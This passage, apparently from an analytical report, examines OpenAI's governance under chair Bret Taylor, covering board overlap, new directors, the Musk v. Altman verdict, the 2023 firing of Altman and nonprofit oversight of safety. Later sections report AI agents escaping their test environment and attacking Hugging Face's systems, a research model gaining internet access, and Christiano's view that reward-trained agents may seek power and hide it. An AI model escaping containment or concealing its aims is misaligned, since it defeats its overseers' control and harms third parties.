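- Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on putting the mission first. The company's chief compliance officer provides it with outside lawyers.
- The company must give the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
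- The company must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. By early September 2026 it had not published a first report.

OpenAI defends the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's board as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Directors who know the business can act quickly and have less trouble getting information, which the 2023 board struggled to do. But in many disputes between the Foundation and the company, the same people would be on both sides.

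### Taylor on spending and risk

In March 2026 Taylor said the Foundation expected to invest "at least $1 billion" over the following year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programs. The first projects would include research on Alzheimer's disease and open health data. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, would lead the work on AI resilience, which covers biosecurity, the effects of AI on children, and independent testing of AI models.

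A billion dollars is a lot for a foundation that was only hiring its first full-time staff that month. But Not For Private Gain points out that it is less than 1% of the Foundation's stake, while US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% a year. The Foundation has a reasonable excuse for a slow start, since its wealth is largely shares in a company that isn't yet publicly traded.

Taylor's omission of oversight is harder to excuse. He described two parts of the Foundation's work, using AI to solve hard problems and preparing society for new ones, but didn't mention the Safety and Security Committee or the Foundation's role in supervising OpenAI. Although an update on grants doesn't have to cover everything, control of OpenAI distinguishes the Foundation from other rich charities.

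Taylor seems to see AI safety as similar to computer security. In October 2025 he compared AI with the internet, which needed an industry to protect power grids, hospitals and banks, and wrote that AI needed its own "resilience layer". That approach suits risks such as hacking or engineered diseases, where defenders can prepare for a threat and repair the damage. It is less suited to the risk that people permanently lose control of AI, because there may then be nobody able to repair the damage.

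His interviews mostly concern business. On a podcast in August 2025, he compared AI to an "Iron Man suit" for workers and discussed how it would affect programmers, according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI chairman Bret Taylor says AI is both a massive opportunity* covers his comparison of the AI boom with the dot-com bubble, a subject he returned to in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chairman Says a Dot-Com-Like Bust Wouldn’t Be All Bad* (2025). His interview with Masters of Scale, a business podcast, has a segment on the importance of safety. But no estimate by Taylor of the risk of an AI catastrophe has turned up, nor any detailed account by him of how one might happen.

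### The new directors of 2026

On 21 July 2026 David Vélez, the founder of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of BNY, joined both boards. The OpenAI Foundation quoted Taylor as saying that their experience would be "invaluable as OpenAI serves more businesses and people around the world". That reason is commercial, but both men have also run heavily regulated companies, and Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs.

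In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) interprets the appointments as preparation for selling shares to the public, possibly in 2027. This is plausible, since boards often recruit people with financial experience before a listing. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during testing, which made the lack of a new safety expert more noticeable.

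Christiano's appointment in September filled that gap. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation quoted Taylor as saying that Christiano's work on AI safety in government and his "technical judgment" would strengthen the board's oversight and the safety committee's work. The Foundation added that it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

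The appointment also helps OpenAI keep a promise to the attorneys general. Delaware required that, within a year of the recapitalization, at least two Foundation directors not sit on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano meet that condition. (Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* wrongly puts Christiano on both boards.) California's wording, which refers to a "current" Foundation director, is less clear. If that means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count.

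Christiano was much blunter about the danger than Taylor has been. He wrote that rapid progress could cause a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these were subjective estimates. He thought the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable.

He thinks that once AI systems fully automate AI research, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade has. Developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. If companies build superintelligence before solving this problem, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and most people could die.

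To Taylor's credit, his board appointed Christiano, who holds these views, and gave him a seat on the committee that can stop a release. A chair who only wanted to reassure investors would have chosen someone less outspoken. Christiano wrote that other committee members, the board and OpenAI's leaders were taking the issues seriously, but that he was not endorsing the company's safety practices by joining. He asked the world to judge OpenAI, like every other AI developer, by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

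## What the chairs and their critics disagree about

OpenAI's chairs and their critics disagree about whether the board was right to dismiss Altman in 2023, whether Taylor is independent enough to lead the board now, and whether nonprofit control changes what OpenAI does about safety. All four chairs testified when Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI came to trial in the spring of 2026. The court heard evidence on these three questions but did not decide them.

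### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

Musk filed the suit in federal court on 5 August 2024. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, he dropped his fraud claims days before the trial opened on 27 April 2026, leaving breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The charitable trust claim was that he had given OpenAI about $38 million on the understanding that it would remain a nonprofit. The unjust enrichment claim was that Altman and Brockman had unfairly profited from OpenAI's change to a for-profit. Musk wanted as much as $134 billion returned to the nonprofit, both men removed from their posts, and the for-profit company unwound.

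Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said that after 2019 OpenAI had treated the nonprofit as a "shell" and moved its staff and intellectual property into the company. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, replied that Musk had donated without conditions, so there was no trust for him to enforce. Sutskever had fallen out with Altman by 2023, but he supported OpenAI on this point, testifying that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

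The jury did not decide that argument. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, its nine members unanimously found that Musk had sued too late (WMOT, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it as the court's own (KTVU, *Live updates*) and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft.

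According to the Free Press Journal, Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He filed in August 2024, so the first claim was too late if he had known enough to bring it before August 2021, and the second if he had known enough before August 2022. OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm in March 2019. Molo pointed to Microsoft's $10 billion deal in 2023, which was within both time limits, but the jurors evidently thought Musk had good reason to sue well before that.

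Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. He is right that the court didn't rule on his accusations. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) notes that the jurors answered only questions about timing. But Musk also wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, which the court didn't find. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the date when the time to sue ran out is a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. No record of a filed appeal has turned up.

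The verdict therefore left OpenAI's structure and leadership in place without approving either. Some of the sworn testimony was awkward for Musk. Altman testified that the other founders once asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died, and that Musk said it should perhaps "pass to my children" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). This is an opponent's recollection, but it fits the 2017 emails, in which Musk asked for initial control.

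Taylor also testified about a takeover offer that OpenAI received from a group led by Musk's company xAI, according to the German broadcaster DW. The offer makes it harder to see Musk simply as a donor defending a charity, since he had tried to buy the charity's assets for a group that included a competitor.

### Whether the board was right to dismiss Altman

Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw the promised review of the dismissal. They chose the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023, according to an update Altman and Taylor added to their first message to staff. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and read more than 30,000 documents.

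OpenAI published a short summary in March 2024, without the interviews or the documents. These were the main findings:

- A breakdown in trust between the board and Altman led to the dismissal.
- The board's public statement accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- Concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances did not cause the decision.
- The board acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond to its concerns.
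- The board had the authority to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

Both sides can find support here, largely because the last finding is so easy to satisfy. Very little that a chief executive does *requires* a board to dismiss him. The summary doesn't answer the harder question of whether a sensible board, knowing what this one knew, could have decided that it no longer trusted Altman enough to keep him. It also confirms that the directors believed Altman had not been candid with them, but not whether they were right.

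Taylor was fairly generous to the old board when he described the review to reporters. Value the Markets' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* quotes him as saying it had "acted in good faith". He also described a breakdown in trust with "Sam and Greg", while the written summary mentions only Altman. If Taylor was being precise, the directors had also lost confidence in Brockman, their chairman, which would help explain why they removed him.

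The new board unanimously backed both men. Altman conceded that he could have handled a dispute with a former director "with more grace and care". Toner and McCauley said in a joint statement that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (*OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, Techlife News, 2024).

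In May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that OpenAI's attempt to govern itself had failed and that governments needed to regulate AI companies, because the pressure to make a profit was too strong. Toner gave examples on a podcast that month, saying that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund.

Taylor and Summers replied in the magazine that they did not accept the two women's account. They pointed to WilmerHale's finding on safety and said that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman forthcoming. Their contact with him is evidence of how he treated the new board, but it can't show how he had treated the old one. Taylor and Summers also had a stake in the matter because they had overseen the review and endorsed his return.

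In 2026 several of the people involved testified under oath. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He had been considering the problem for about a year and spent months gathering evidence. In video testimony, Toner described a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", rather than a single cause.

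Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The article also reports that she blamed Musk for "creating chaos" among executives, but AI Law Wiki reports that she blamed Altman, which is much more plausible because Musk had left years before. But Murati also said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, and that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" during the crisis.

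Altman denied the central charge, saying "I was not trying to deceive the board" and blaming "misunderstandings". When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, he answered, "I do not think so." He called his removal an "incredible betrayal".

The testimony also complicates WilmerHale's finding that safety was not the reason for Altman's removal. Wang reports that Sutskever worried Altman's conduct was unsuitable for keeping AI development safe. The two accounts are compatible, because the directors may have had no complaint about any particular product but still thought they could not oversee safety through a chief executive whose information they didn't trust. In their reply, Taylor and Summers address product safety but largely pass over the concern about oversight.

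None of these witnesses is neutral. Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024. But Sutskever also has a reason to avoid damaging the company, since he estimates he holds about $7 billion of its stock. Still, three people who worked with Altman in different roles gave similar accounts under oath. On the present evidence, the directors had a good reason to act but handled it badly. They gave Altman no hearing, and Sutskever described the attempt as a "Hail Mary". He later signed the letter calling for Altman's return because he feared the company would be destroyed.

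More testimony about Altman's character probably won't change many minds. Outsiders would learn more from reading Sutskever's memo alongside WilmerHale's evidence, because they could compare particular statements Altman made with what he knew at the time.

### Whether Taylor is independent

Taylor was never an OpenAI employee, but his critics object to his other ties. Their fullest recent case is the *OpenAI Report Card* of October 2026, by campaigners who had written to California's attorney general in May about weak oversight. They start from the view that it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit, so their grades are best treated as advocacy.

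Their simplest point is that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Taylor, also sit on the board of the company the Foundation is supposed to control. If the Foundation's board still decides by simple majority, the other two, Kolter and Christiano, would need the votes of at least four of those nine to win when everyone is present.

OpenAI argues that the overlap between its boards keeps directors informed. On safety, the overlap may matter less than one would expect from the number of shared directors, because a director who follows the mission-only rule in the agreement with California has the same duty on both boards.

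The conflict is sharper over money. The Foundation might want to sell shares, get more staff from the company, or oppose the terms of a public offering. Taylor chairs both boards, so he cannot speak for one against the other without publicly opposing a board he leads.

Taylor also runs Sierra, a company that makes AI customer-service agents for other businesses. Sierra is a customer of OpenAI and, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, one of its "Frontier Partners". Sierra could gain from early access to a model or better terms, and it could lose if OpenAI delayed a release it was counting on. There is no public evidence that Taylor has used his position to help Sierra. In 2024 he also gave up his seat on the Safety and Security Committee, which decides whether to delay releases.

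In March 2024, OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, adopted new governance guidelines and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. It didn't give the policy's terms or mention Sierra in the announcement. The usual remedy would be for Taylor to leave the room, or at least not vote, whenever a decision affects his company. No list of such recusals has turned up, so outsiders can't check whether the policy works.

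Taylor's pay is a smaller concern. ProPublica's extract of the 2024 tax return shows $140,000 from organizations related to the nonprofit and nothing from the nonprofit. D'Angelo and another outside director, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, received the same amount, so Taylor doesn't appear to have earned extra for being chair. A fee of that size is unlikely to sway a wealthy technology executive. But it is a change, as Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo received nothing in any year up to 2023, when they voted to dismiss Altman.

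Taylor's board also has to police other people's conflicts of interest. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the agreement with California, when Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all personally held Cerebras shares. It puts Altman's stake in Helion, a fusion company that has discussed selling power to OpenAI, at about $1.7 billion. His stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI are reportedly worth more than $2 billion in total.

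The campaigners call this "self-dealing", but their evidence doesn't establish that. OpenAI needs chips and electricity, and may have paid a fair price for both. But someone without a stake has to check the prices, and D'Angelo, one of the longest-serving outside directors, holds Cerebras shares himself. A congressional committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the US securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

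OpenAI's board, which Taylor chairs, decides whether he counts as independent despite his tie to Sierra. It could answer most of the criticism by explaining its decision publicly and listing the votes he has sat out.

### Whether nonprofit control changes what OpenAI does about safety

Taylor's side cites the committee's formal powers and Kolter's testimony that it had twice asked for a model to be delayed. The critics point to an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which AI agents the company was testing escaped their test environment despite the committee's oversight and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

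The *OpenAI Report Card* links that incident to a longer decline. The campaigners write that OpenAI removed the word "safety" from its mission statement during the restructuring and, over about two years, dissolved four teams that worked on safety. It closed the last of them, Preparedness, shortly before the incident. They also cite Not For Private Gain's objection that a few part-time directors cannot supervise all this.

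The Hugging Face incident is stronger evidence than the closing of a team, because a company can close a team and move the same people and work elsewhere. Much of the public case for the committee concerns its power to delay a launch, but the agents in that incident did their damage before any launch. The committee can also require other safety measures, and it had oversight of the review that followed. Nothing public shows whether it had asked for tighter containment before the incident.

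OpenAI then paused some of its work twice. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding them for good results. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. These pauses presumably slowed OpenAI relative to its competitors, so they are evidence against some critics' claim that it never puts safety first.

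They are poor evidence for nonprofit control, though, unless the nonprofit had something to do with them. An ordinary company might also stop work after an embarrassing failure, to avoid lawsuits or a worse accident. The available evidence links the main safety decisions since 2024 to these bodies:

| Decision | Body on record as deciding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the committee power to delay releases, September 2024 | The nonprofit's board | Unanimous written consent, cited in the agreement with California |
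| Requesting two delays to a model | The Safety and Security Committee | Kolter's testimony |
| Closing the Preparedness team, 2026 | OpenAI, with no board vote found | *OpenAI Report Card* |
| Pausing some reinforcement learning, August 2026 | OpenAI, with no board vote found | Company announcement |
| Appointing Christiano, September 2026 | The Foundation's board | Foundation announcement |
| Pausing frontier training, September 2026 | OpenAI, with no board vote found | Company announcement |

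The board has clearly decided who oversees safety and what powers they have. Apart from the two delays, decisions about particular models or training runs are much harder to trace to the board or its committee. Directors may have pressed for the pauses in private, or management may have expected them to object and acted first. Either would be a real effect of nonprofit control that outsiders couldn't see.

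The critics also point to 2023, when the board used its strongest power and fired Altman, but employees and Microsoft made the decision impossible to sustain. Zilis, who served on the board until that year, testified that the structure built to protect the mission seemed to have been "ripped out or lost its teeth". She is close to Musk and was at first his co-plaintiff, and as a director she had voted for the Microsoft investment that he objected to. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied demanding Altman's return and said the company had been trying to stabilize OpenAI, though by his own account Microsoft was preparing to hire the staff if they left.

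The present board has more detailed legal powers than the 2023 board had, but it would face a similar threat if it tried to stop something that most employees and investors wanted. Kolter described a lack of pushback, which may mean that management respects the committee's authority, or that the committee has not yet asked it to give up much.

According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face incident, and in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and its rival Anthropic about their safety incidents. OpenAI has asked California for stronger rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits. An audit could compare the committee's requests with management's plans to identify any release or training run that went differently because a nonprofit was in charge.
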